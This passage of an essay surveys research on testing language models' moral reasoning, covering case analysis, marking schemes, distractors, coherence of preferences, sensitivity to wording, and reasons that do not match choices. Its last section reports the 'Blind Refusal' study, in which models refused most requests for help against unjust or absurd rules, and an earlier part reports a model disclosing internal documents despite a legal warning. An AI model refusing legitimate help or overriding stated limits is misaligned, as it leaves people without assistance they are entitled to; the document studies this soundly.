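A model might still pass all six by learning a separate habit for each. A tester can check for this by changing a case so that the model's stated reason no longer applies. Suppose the model's explanation is that the husband did wrong because the doctor was deciding how hard to work. The tester then changes the story so that the doctor had retired before they met. If the verdict against the husband is just as firm and the explanation still includes the doctor's working hours, the verdict probably didn't depend on that reason. If the model gives a different reason for condemning him, such as ten years of deceit, the result is harder to interpret, because an act can be wrong for several reasons at once.

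The abilities Hills lists don't include moral sensitivity, so that needs its own test. A tester could give the model the couple's bank statements, calendars and messages, ask for help with their household budget, and see whether it notices that one of them is working nights for money they don't need. Snoswell and colleagues would like tests to go further and use the unedited records that a working AI agent produces and receives, including long stretches in which nothing morally important happens. Otherwise, a model can infer that something is wrong merely because someone is asking.

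### Whether people would pass

In Moore and Gottlieb's notes, a student asks whether we could prove that people are morally competent by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for language models. Many people would fail some of these tests. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Many of his subjects kept condemning this after they had run out of reasons. These subjects might do no better than a language model on the sperm-donation case.

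People are not perfectly consistent either, so almost everyone would fail a test that required perfect consistency. It makes sense to give the same test to people whose judgement we trust and see how they perform.

The same score may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Few people have read the answers to a psychologist's questionnaire, and nobody could memorise as many as a language model can, so a person who passes a well-known test is less likely than a model to have done so by imitation. We also usually know other things about people, such as how they have treated their friends over many years. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a model, provided that some possible result would be enough to show understanding.

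Failure can also have causes other than a lack of ethical understanding. A tired person may misread a question, and a model may mishandle the format of a multiple-choice test. Many psychological tests check for typical human errors, so a model could avoid all of those errors and still have weaknesses that the tests weren't designed to find.

### Testing where reasonable people disagree

All of this is easier if the tester knows which answers are right, but people who have thought carefully about abortion or assisted dying still disagree. Haas and colleagues call this part of the problem of pluralism. Morality varies across cultures and areas of life, and according to UAB Reporter, they think testing for it may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

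Taking a vote does not solve the problem. Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining people's judgements can produce an inconsistent set, even if each person is consistent. Suppose three raters consider whether a doctor wronged a patient by not mentioning a side effect. They agree that she did if and only if the side effect was serious and she had time to mention it. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks the side effect was serious but the doctor had no time, and Carla thinks she had time but it wasn't serious. A majority thinks the side effect was serious, and a majority thinks the doctor had time, but a majority also denies that she wronged the patient. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

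Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is reasonable instead of whether it is right. A reasonable agent, in their view, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. The *lab overview* from Lazar's group, the MINT Research Lab, similarly lists four things to test: noticing what matters, connecting reasons to the facts, getting from reasons to verdicts, and reaching judgements that fit together. The group thinks people disagree less about these than about verdicts.

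Henselmans and colleagues applied a version of this idea to nine models, using 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferable answer. One language model identifies the type of argument behind a verdict, such as an argument from consequences, and puts the critical questions for that type to the model under test, which has to answer them. Two language models then score whether its claims are believable, relevant and sufficient, and people decide when the two disagree about whether the defence failed. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both do well on this test. However, every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine used a different type of argument in its final justification than in its earlier reasoning for at least 20% of the dilemmas. So a good defence of a verdict may not reveal how the model reached it.

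*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes to measure competence by the structure of a model's judgements instead of comparing them with people's. But a clever defender of slavery could pass a purely structural test. To exclude him, the tester has to make a moral judgement that his verdict is unacceptable, and many testers in 1800 would have got that judgement wrong.

Testers can reduce the effect of this limitation by using different cases for different purposes. They can check verdicts on cases where people are confident for good reasons, such as slavery, and check reasoning on disputed ones. Even on disputed cases, some answers are clearly bad. People on both sides of the abortion debate would agree that a verdict should not depend on the day of the week or the order in which the options appear, so a tester can vary these details without taking a side.

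Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, interpret the roadmap's problem of pluralism differently, as the problem that a language model can answer from many incompatible moral viewpoints and may have no stable one of its own. Changing viewpoints is a defect only if nobody has asked the model to do so, since a good ethics teacher can also argue like a Confucian on request and like a utilitarian a minute later. Testers can distinguish the two cases by comparing the model's answers when they request another viewpoint with its answers when they only reword the question.

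## What tests of reasoning about single cases have found

In 2025 Kilov and colleagues tested six language models on five skills: identifying a case's morally relevant features, judging how important each one is, saying why it matters, reaching an overall conclusion, and noticing what else one would need to know. They began with twelve cases from earlier research. In one, a technology company sends Emma, a reviewer with a large following, a product she finds poor and possibly harmful. She has to decide whether to criticise it publicly or keep quiet and stay on good terms with the company. Each model analysed every case, and members of the public analysed three each. Then 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and said which was better on each skill.

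The models did at least as well as the public on all five skills, and four of the models did significantly better at picking out relevant features. But Emma's case contains little except the facts that create her dilemma, so the models had few irrelevant details to rule out. The cases might also have been in the models' training data.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new cases from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at judging their importance. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as the public did. The judges rated professional philosophers' analyses no higher than the public's.

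These differences were modest. The researchers summarised the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a number $\beta$ and sets the public's at 0. The probability that a judge prefers a system's analysis to the public's is then

$P = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the worst at picking out features in the new cases. Its $\beta$ of $-0.35$ means that judges would choose its analysis over the human one about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, the best model on the published cases, had a $\beta$ of $0.33$, which means that judges would choose its analysis about 58% of the time.

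Kilov and colleagues also compared each model's first attempt with the best of several human analyses of each case, so a model could lose narrowly and still do as well as most of the people. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the new cases differed from the old in familiarity, wording and irrelevant detail, so it is hard to say which change hurt the models. Developers have long since replaced all six models.

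Lazar, who worked on this study, wrote in 2026 that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features. The experiment does not support the claim about philosophers, who analysed only the new cases. On those cases, no model did significantly better than the public at this skill.

### Marking schemes written by philosophers

Judges who choose between two analyses may reward style as well as reasoning. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) uses marking schemes instead. Researchers at several universities and the data company Scale AI collected 1,000 dilemmas and paid 53 experts in moral philosophy to list what a good analysis of each should include or avoid. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. In others an AI agent must decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting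 rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria and gave each a weight, from 3 for a critically important point to −3 for a seriously damaging one. A language model then checks each analysis against the criteria for that dilemma.

On average, the fourteen models in the first round met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about logical process, which measure whether an analysis explains how conflicting considerations relate to one another. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) illustrate the gap in *MoReBench*, a summary for Scale AI, with the case of a school chess programme. The students rely so heavily on an AI tutor that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but with less help they might do badly in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned that the tutor could hinder learning and then dropped the point. GPT-5-mini weighed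 independence against support and suggested adapting the amount of help. Handoko, Siegel and Lee conclude that models are good at avoiding safety violations but badly undertrained in the reasoning that moral conflicts require.

The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An analysis that says very little can avoid harmful advice, but it has to spell out the right step to meet a criterion about logic. The figures also come from thinking traces, the notes a model writes before its answer, and the researchers could see only summaries of these for some models, including OpenAI's. Smaller models beat larger ones in several model families, possibly because they write out more of their steps. So a low score may mean that a model skipped a step, or only that the step did not appear in its notes.

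### Letting the models write the marking schemes

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underestimates the models because it asked the philosophers to list everything a good analysis should cover but asked the models only to analyse the case. People advising a friend don't normally mention twenty considerations. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' instructions and had them write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas. A language model then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's scheme. The table shows five of the seven models they tested.

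| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its marking scheme | Score of its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, the measure may be too easy to satisfy, because a long list with general entries, such as "considers everyone affected", will match much of what any philosopher writes. One test would be to count how many of the philosophers' points appear in a list that the model wrote for a different dilemma. Judging whether 89% is what an expert would achieve also requires counting how many appear in a second philosopher's list.

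The models' schemes also contained points that the philosophers had left out, 2.26 times as many as the other way round. But nearly two-thirds of this surplus concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The two sides were about even on consequences, harm and benefit, with 878 extra points from the models and 917 from the philosophers. Differences of substance included deception or manipulation, which the models raised far more often (185 extra points to 23), and effects on careers, money or reputation, which the philosophers raised more often.

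Zhu and Lazar then looked at why the models' ordinary analyses had scored so low. Under the *MoReBench* instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new criteria, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4's score rose about as much as the others', so its revisions do not seem to have favoured its own answers.

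Some of the old criteria were probably unfair because they combined two demands or required a point to be made in a particular way. But general criteria are also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 on the new version, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either a small model analyses dilemmas almost as well as one of the best models of early 2026, or the revised test no longer distinguishes between them.

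*MoReBench* provides a partial human comparison. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and the ones they meant to be good averaged 0.53 to 0.55. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 100, but its printed formula runs from −1 to 1, so these averages could mean about 54 or about 77 out of 100. The models scored between 63 and 75 on the original criteria, so the experts did either clearly worse than the models or slightly better. In either case, a score of 70 is not evidence that models reason badly.

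Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis. They accept that a model could write excellent marking schemes and still miss what matters in a messier situation, and they leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Lazar is bolder in his essay, writing that competence with single written cases is "either solved or solvable", though "solvable" is easier to defend than "solved".

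### Whether irrelevant details distract the models

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They put short, unrelated stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the right act, by 30 percentage points on average. Gemma 3 4B became 48 points more likely to call everyday acts wrong. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

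A few months later, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, using some of the same stories. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of cases about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, in settings from family life to public institutions, and kept 1,000. Eight models from early 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case. The models then repeated the task with distractions: one of Shaw's stories, extra details in the case, or an unrelated chat beforehand.

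The researchers measured how closely the features from the two versions matched, without anyone having to judge whether the lists were right. A separate program turned each feature into a long series of numbers representing its meaning, and a score of 1 meant the same direction in this space of meanings. The average for each model was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did much worse, with several scores no higher than those for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect a failure.

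Part of the disagreement is about which models the researchers tested. Three of the four main models in the study by Shaw and colleagues have only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large one. In their 2026 study, Kilov and colleagues tested far more capable models, which had time to reason before answering.

The two groups also measured different things. Shaw's group measured verdicts, which could change after a story about a foul smell even if a model listed exactly the same features, because it might give some of them less weight. The reasoning of one of Shaw's models, Qwen3 4B, suggests how a verdict might shift. After a story about a messy roommate, it considered that the user might be in a bad mood, and so what the user was likely to do. It had mistakenly switched from judging what someone should do to predicting what they would do, and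 a list of relevant features would not reveal that mistake.

The similarity score is also rather coarse. Suppose a model lists eight features in the undisturbed case. After a distraction, seven of them have a close match, at 0.9, but the model has missed the eighth entirely, so its nearest match is only 0.6. The average is

$\dfrac{7 \times 0.9 + 0.6}{8} \approx 0.86$

This equals the best score any model achieved, even though the missing feature might be the one that decides the case. Kilov and colleagues admit that the changes in the number of features could reflect moral differences their measure is too coarse to detect.

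The models may have done better here than in 2025 because of how the cases were chosen. The researchers removed morally loaded words for the earlier study, but for the later one they used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to select cases with many such words, and preferred the clearest examples of each kind of concern. A model that only reacts to words like "betrayed" would do well on such cases, with or without the extra details. Those details diluted the moral vocabulary, but the original sentences were still meant to carry the same moral content.

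Lazar says the models "see right through the noise", though he calls the measure far from perfect. The result makes it unlikely that a stray anecdote changes what a leading model identifies in a clearly written case. An anecdote might still change the model's verdict, and researchers could test this by repeating Shaw's experiment on current models.

### From written cases to video

The writer of a case chooses which details to mention, but a video includes many more. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on videos filmed by people wearing cameras. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the model has to choose what the wearer should do next and why. The official answer is to get to dry ground first, rather than step straight in or move away. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right act and the right reason 54% of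 the time, compared with 92% for people. Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

People were bound to do well, since two of them had checked every question and the researchers had settled any disagreements. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Lazar's group, describes a video of someone partway through mowing a lawn. *EgoNormia*'s answer is to rake up the clippings next, though most people would finish mowing first.

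Li and colleagues therefore dropped the multiple-choice format. For 190 clips, annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes each listing the visible facts, the reasons those facts provide and the acts those reasons support. Twelve models had to produce such an analysis themselves from about five seconds of video. Each received one score for the acts it proposed ($Q_A$), one for the facts it mentioned ($Q_F$) and one for attaching the right facts and reasons to each act ($Q_S$). The overall score is

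$R = (Q_A \times Q_F \times Q_S)^{1/3}$

Because the scores are multiplied together, a model cannot make up for a missing justification by proposing a sensible act. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385. The models were usually best at the facts and worst at proposing the full range of reasonable acts. Even when an act was roughly right, the reasons for it could be weak. In a badminton clip, the wearer is holding out the shuttlecock to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL 8B suggested serving it over the net. This was close enough to score well as an act, but the model's explanation was about how rallies usually go and left out the player waiting to take the shuttlecock.

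A score of 0.385 may be less poor than it sounds, because three people who watched 30 of the clips and said what they would do next scored only 0.257 when matched against the annotators' acts. When the models simply had to name an act, they scored between 0.28 and 0.39 across all the clips. Li and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the shortfall arises because there are more reasonable things to do next than any list contains. Mowing a lawn and returning a shuttlecock also involve few moral reasons, and someone who is bad at badminton could still see at once that a child in the room was frightened.

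The video studies do not show whether models are good or bad at noticing what matters morally outside written cases, and Lazar's confidence about text does not extend to other kinds of cases.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) criticises the common practice in machine ethics research of asking what a model values and treating the answer as a measure of how well it reasons. A survey can show that a model cares about fairness as much as most people do without showing that it can work out what is fair.

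*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of the second ability, using arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. One argument is about a machine that would give you a life of perfect pleasure, cut off from reality. The premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure were all that mattered, and that refusing is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge matter too. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of value in itself. The model gets either the premises or the conclusion and has to supply the other.

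This is close to two of the abilities on Hills's list, getting from a reason to a verdict and from a verdict to the reason, although the arguments are about general theories and not about what someone should do. Kierans and colleagues scored the answers with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct claims that the model gives):

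$F_1 = \dfrac{2 \times precision \times recall}{precision + recall}$

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. The researchers read one model's reasoning and found that it often lost points for reasons that had little to do with ethics. It listed several possible conclusions when only one counted as correct, or split a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two and got no credit for either half. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 0.80 but a precision of 0.34. Telling it how many premises to give raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66.

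Five newer models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when each was given the instructions that worked best for it. Those scores are inflated because the researchers chose the best instructions after seeing the results. When every model was given the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. There is no human score for comparison, and the marking was done by a model that agreed only moderately with a person.

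Removing the encyclopedia passage barely reduced the models' performance and sometimes improved it. The models had evidently learned these famous arguments already, so the test may measure memory as much as reasoning. This is another instance of the facsimile problem. A better test would use new arguments of the same form, about cases no philosopher has discussed.

People and models can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. In an experiment reported in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and models judged the same cases and then selected the moral principles behind their verdicts. For principles about duties, the overlap was only 0.235, measured as the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number chosen by at least one side. If a person picks honesty and loyalty and a model picks honesty and fairness, the overlap is about 0.33.

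The leading models agreed with one another much more than with people, and more than the people agreed among themselves. A model with human-like verdicts may therefore not have human-like reasons for them. The low overlap between the models' reasons and people's does not mean that the models were wrong, since an act can be wrong for several reasons. The models might agree with one another because they all detect something people miss, or just because their developers trained them on similar text.

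### What the scores support about analytical competence

The best models of early 2026 can probably pick out the relevant considerations in a short written dilemma, and say why they matter, at least as well as most people. The much weaker models of 2025 could already give reasons and reach conclusions about as well as the public, even in unfamiliar cases full of irrelevant detail. These studies do not cover the stronger models released since. How well models weigh considerations against one another is less certain, because the best evidence comes from marking schemes that are either too strict or so lenient that nearly everyone passes.

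Several of the discouraging results improved when researchers changed the instructions or the marking but not the model. This fits the implementation claim better than the structural one, though Sarma could say the researchers had only found better ways to bring out an imitation.

These tests can't easily rule out her reply, because the experimenters mostly changed details that should make no difference. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave the same vague list of considerations every time would get a perfect score for stability. To exclude such a model, an experimenter would also have to change facts that do matter, as Haas and colleagues suggest, and see whether the right considerations disappear from the list.

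## What tests of consistency and conduct have found

Someone who understands why one act is wrong should judge similar acts accordingly, and should usually act on those judgements. A model could write an excellent reply to the trust-fund letter without doing either. Lazar notes that current models can easily justify any side of a problem, so one good justification is a poor guide to what a model will conclude or do next. In his terms, a model is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same letter twice, robust if changing the couple's names doesn't change its answer, and coherent if its answers to different letters make sense together. He considers coherence the frontier for moral reasoning in AI.

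In an early test, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires that psychologists had based on the same theory. One asks how much considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty matter in general, and the other asks how wrong particular acts are. The models were reasonably consistent by human standards within each questionnaire, but their general values contradicted their judgements of particular acts, which Nunes and colleagues call hypocrisy. The models may have learned to answer each questionnaire separately, but a system that rates loyalty as unimportant and then condemns disloyalty harshly is not basing its judgements on the values it endorses. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer tests are more demanding.

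### Better outcomes that lose

Suppose a model has to say which of two states of the world it would prefer. It prefers a town whose clinic sees most patients within a day ($A_4$) to one whose library opens on Sundays ($B$). It also agrees that a clinic that sees nearly all patients within a day ($A_5$) is better than $A_4$. But when it has to choose between $A_5$ and the library, it chooses the library. Its preferences then go round in a circle:

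$A_5 \succ A_4 \succ B \succ A_5$

No scores could represent these preferences, because $A_5$ would need a higher score than itself.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for failures of this kind. They made 100 ladders, each with seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best. More than half the ladders were about American politics, personal finances or human well-being. Each model compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed half the time. As the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often. If it chooses the seven versions 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20, the drop from 10 to 9 means it has failed on that ladder and statement.

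Across 16 model configurations, the choices kept the right order in 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When most of the same models compared two versions from one ladder directly, however, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They could tell which outcome was better, but their choices often didn't preserve that order when they compared each outcome with something else.

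The measure is strict, since one different answer out of 20 can cause a failure. Seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even the lowest score is far better than chance. A model whose choices never change also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choices showed a clear trend in only 58% of cases, the fewest of any configuration. Unchanging choices can be sensible if every version of the clinic is better than the library. The lowest score came from a model that had only been pre-trained. The researchers read its exact probabilities instead of counting answers, so dips too small to affect a count could make it fail. Otherwise, its choices followed a steady trend about as closely as those of the best chat models. The gap between 10% and 80% therefore probably exaggerates how much later training improves coherence.

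Ajayi and colleagues' results did not support the 2025 argument by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more coherent values. The "mini" version of GPT-5.4 beat the full-sized one whether or not the models could reason before answering. Reasoning mattered more than size, raising the full-sized model's score from 41.3% to 58.6% and the smallest version's from 25.3% to 58.2%, although it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Optimisation produced all these systems, so it cannot explain why some are so much more coherent than others, or why the same model improves when it can reason first. The implementation claim explains these differences more easily.

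Lazar suggests, more specifically, that training may give a model a character that is coherent on subjects close to the training examples, while on other subjects the model falls back on the jumble of viewpoints it learned in pre-training. His group has not yet tested this. The study's breakdown by subject includes too little data to help, because the low score for religion comes from one ladder and the low score for personal freedom from three.

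No human took the test, which would have required 4,200 choices for each ladder. Lazar accepts that people are rarely coherent, but points out that institutions and other people hold them to account when they aren't.

### Ranking wrongs

The ladders are about which outcomes a model prefers, and many of them have little to do with morality. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgements directly by asking five models which of two wrongs was worse. They used six sets of wrongs of varying severity. Each set contained seven wrongs that violated different principles, such as not injuring people, being fair and being loyal, which makes 21 pairs. Each model answered every set in two orders, so the five models produced 60 complete sets of answers.

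In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fitted some ranking of the wrongs from worst to least bad. A set counted if the model was even slightly more likely to choose the higher-ranked wrong in every pair. When the researchers required a probability of at least 90% in every pair, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

A pass rate of 60% shows that the models' judgements had a good deal of structure, because a model that tossed a coin for each pair would pass only about 1 time in 416. There are $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ ways to answer 21 questions, and only $7! = 5{,}040$ of them contain no circle.

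More worryingly, this structure depended on which wrong came first in the question, which has no bearing on how wrong either act is. Swapping the two changed the ranking, or the circles in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' moral answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)".

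When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For at least three of those four, no single set of answers matched the averaged ranking. The researchers conclude that averaging created an illusion of order. That may be too harsh, because an average can reveal a real tendency that the order of the options hides. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of calling assault worse than disloyalty, but whichever option comes first gains 0.3. The probability for assault will be 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and the average recovers the 0.6. However, a user who asks once sees the answer for only one order, and cannot tell whether the probability for assault was 0.9 or 0.3.

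People seem to avoid circular judgements better than models do. Earlier research cited by Wasson and colleagues found that human moral judgements can generally be ranked, allowing for some variation between answers. But the order of the options affects people too, and nobody has settled whether it affects models more. The models also had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off, because the method relies on the probability of the first token. The ladder results suggest that some of them would have done better with reasoning switched on.

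### One dilemma in five wordings

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, from September 2026, tested what models do when they act for someone. Nine models each played an agent in three invented situations. In one, the agent advises a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of her budget, and must decide whether to recommend it anyway. In another, the agent detects a chemical leak after being told to wait for a legal review. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial company asks what data the company collects, and the agent is supposed to send a link to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation with the same facts in different words, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each combination 100 times.

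Changing only the wording could greatly change how often a model took an action. The largest difference was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which hardly ever took an action with one wording and almost always took it with another at the same level of stakes. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one comparison.

On average across the five wordings, though, most models responded to the stakes in an orderly way. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, the rate either moved steadily in one direction or hardly moved. GPT-5.4 was an exception. It recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price.

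The researchers also added facts that settled each dilemma. In the financial situation, Claude Sonnet kept disclosing details from internal documents even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 handled every settled version correctly, although it was inconsistent when the situation was ambiguous. A model can therefore be consistent because it ignores facts that should change its answer, and it would still get a high score on a test that measured only consistency.

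The paper offers two explanations for the effect of wording. A model may have a settled way of deciding that the wording disturbs, in which case better training could reduce the disturbance. Or there may be nothing underneath, because next-token prediction makes every verdict depend on the surface of the text. These come close to the implementation claim and the structural claim, and the researchers think their data fit both. The orderly response to price slightly favours a settled way of deciding, because it survived averaging over five wordings. A defender of the other explanation could say that the price is only more text. Developers could test this by training a model to give the same verdict however they word some dilemmas, and then checking whether it becomes steadier on dilemmas of a different kind. (Sarma, who infers a missing capacity from other unreliable behaviour, might see the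 swings as more evidence that models have no real commitments.)

Wording affects people as well. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number who would be saved, 72% chose the programme whose outcome was certain. When they gave the number who would die, 22% chose the same programme. The facts were the same, but the descriptions drew attention to different things, whereas the paraphrases were meant to be neutral. We don't know how steady a single person's answers would be, because nobody can ask someone the same question a hundred times without them remembering it.

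### Biases larger than people's

Some biases in models' moral verdicts are exaggerated versions of human ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge causing harm more severely than allowing it, which psychologists call omission bias. The models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people did. But they were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

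A second experiment, with 490 people, confirmed the stronger omission bias. In the same experiment, Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. Suppose someone knows that a colleague is falsifying expenses. A model with this bias may say "no" both when she asks whether she should report him and when she asks whether she should keep quiet, giving her opposite advice about the same choice.

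Omission bias alone is weak evidence against understanding, since people have it too and some philosophers defend a moral difference between acting and allowing. The preference for "no" is stronger evidence, because it depends on grammar. But GPT-4o did not have it, so optimisation does not inevitably produce it. Outside moral dilemmas, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that 45 models showed human-like biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of decisions, and that larger models and more specific instructions reduced these biases, which again suggests that developers can lessen the problem.

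### Reasons and choices that don't match

A model's explanation may also not match its choice. In March 2026, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compared the two in 13 models, using a theory by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He sorted people's moral reasons into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract principles. The models discussed six well-known dilemmas, including one about a man called Heinz who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models assigned each answer to a stage.

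The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults, half of whom reason mainly about rules and social order. Most models made choices that fitted their reasons, but a few, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, gave reasons from the top stages for choices that seemed to belong to stages three and four. The mismatch was smallest in two large models trained specially for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

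This is the paper's most direct evidence for moral ventriloquism, but Kohlberg classified reasons, and almost any choice can go with reasons from any stage. Heinz might steal the drug because a life matters more than property, or because his family would expect it of him. He might refuse because he is afraid of prison, or because he thinks people should keep fair laws even when doing so causes great harm. It is therefore unclear what makes a choice belong to stage four. A better test would check whether the stated reason supports the choice, without assigning a stage to either. The models also only stated what to do in a story, which is weak evidence of how they behave when they act.

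The models' reasons stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models weren't responding to the details. But a moral philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas while reaching different verdicts for different reasons. The smaller mismatch in the two reasoning models fits the implementation claim, though these two differ from the others in more than their training.

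### Refusing to help against bad rules

Someone who understands why people should follow rules can also recognise a rule that nobody has good reason to follow. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models recognise such rules and act accordingly. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule set by an authority such as a national government, an employer, a landlord or a club. In most cases the rule had an obvious defect: the authority had no right to make it, it was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. In one case, a journalist wanted help evading an authoritarian government's censorship. In the remaining cases the rule was fair and a good adviser would refuse to help.

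Eighteen model configurations helped with 24.6% of requests that went against defective rules and 4.2% of requests that went against fair ones. They were somewhat sensitive to the difference but still declined about three-quarters of the requests that the researchers thought deserved help. Answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer, but didn't explain how to do what the user had asked, counted as declining.

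Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. More than half of the requests for help getting around defective rules involved information that could be dangerous in other circumstances, such as how to get past a security system. The models still declined 59.6% of the rest. A model also has only the user's account, and a tenant who calls a landlord's rule absurd may have left out relevant facts.

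The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases with defective rules, often before refusing to help. Human reviewers found that the language model grading the answers gave credit for this too readily, so the true figure is probably lower. A model that explains that a rule is unjust and then declines to help may still understand the ethical issue. A court clerk can likewise think a filing deadline is absurd and still turn away late papers because the decision isn't hers.

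Lazar attributes the refusals to how developers train the models after pre-training, and thinks that OpenAI's written specification tells its models to behave this way. The differences between developers support him, since optimisation alone would not explain why one company's models refuse so much more than another's. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests to break defective rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with a third of requests to break fair rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the two kinds of rule apart. Claude and Gemini were best at distinguishing them.

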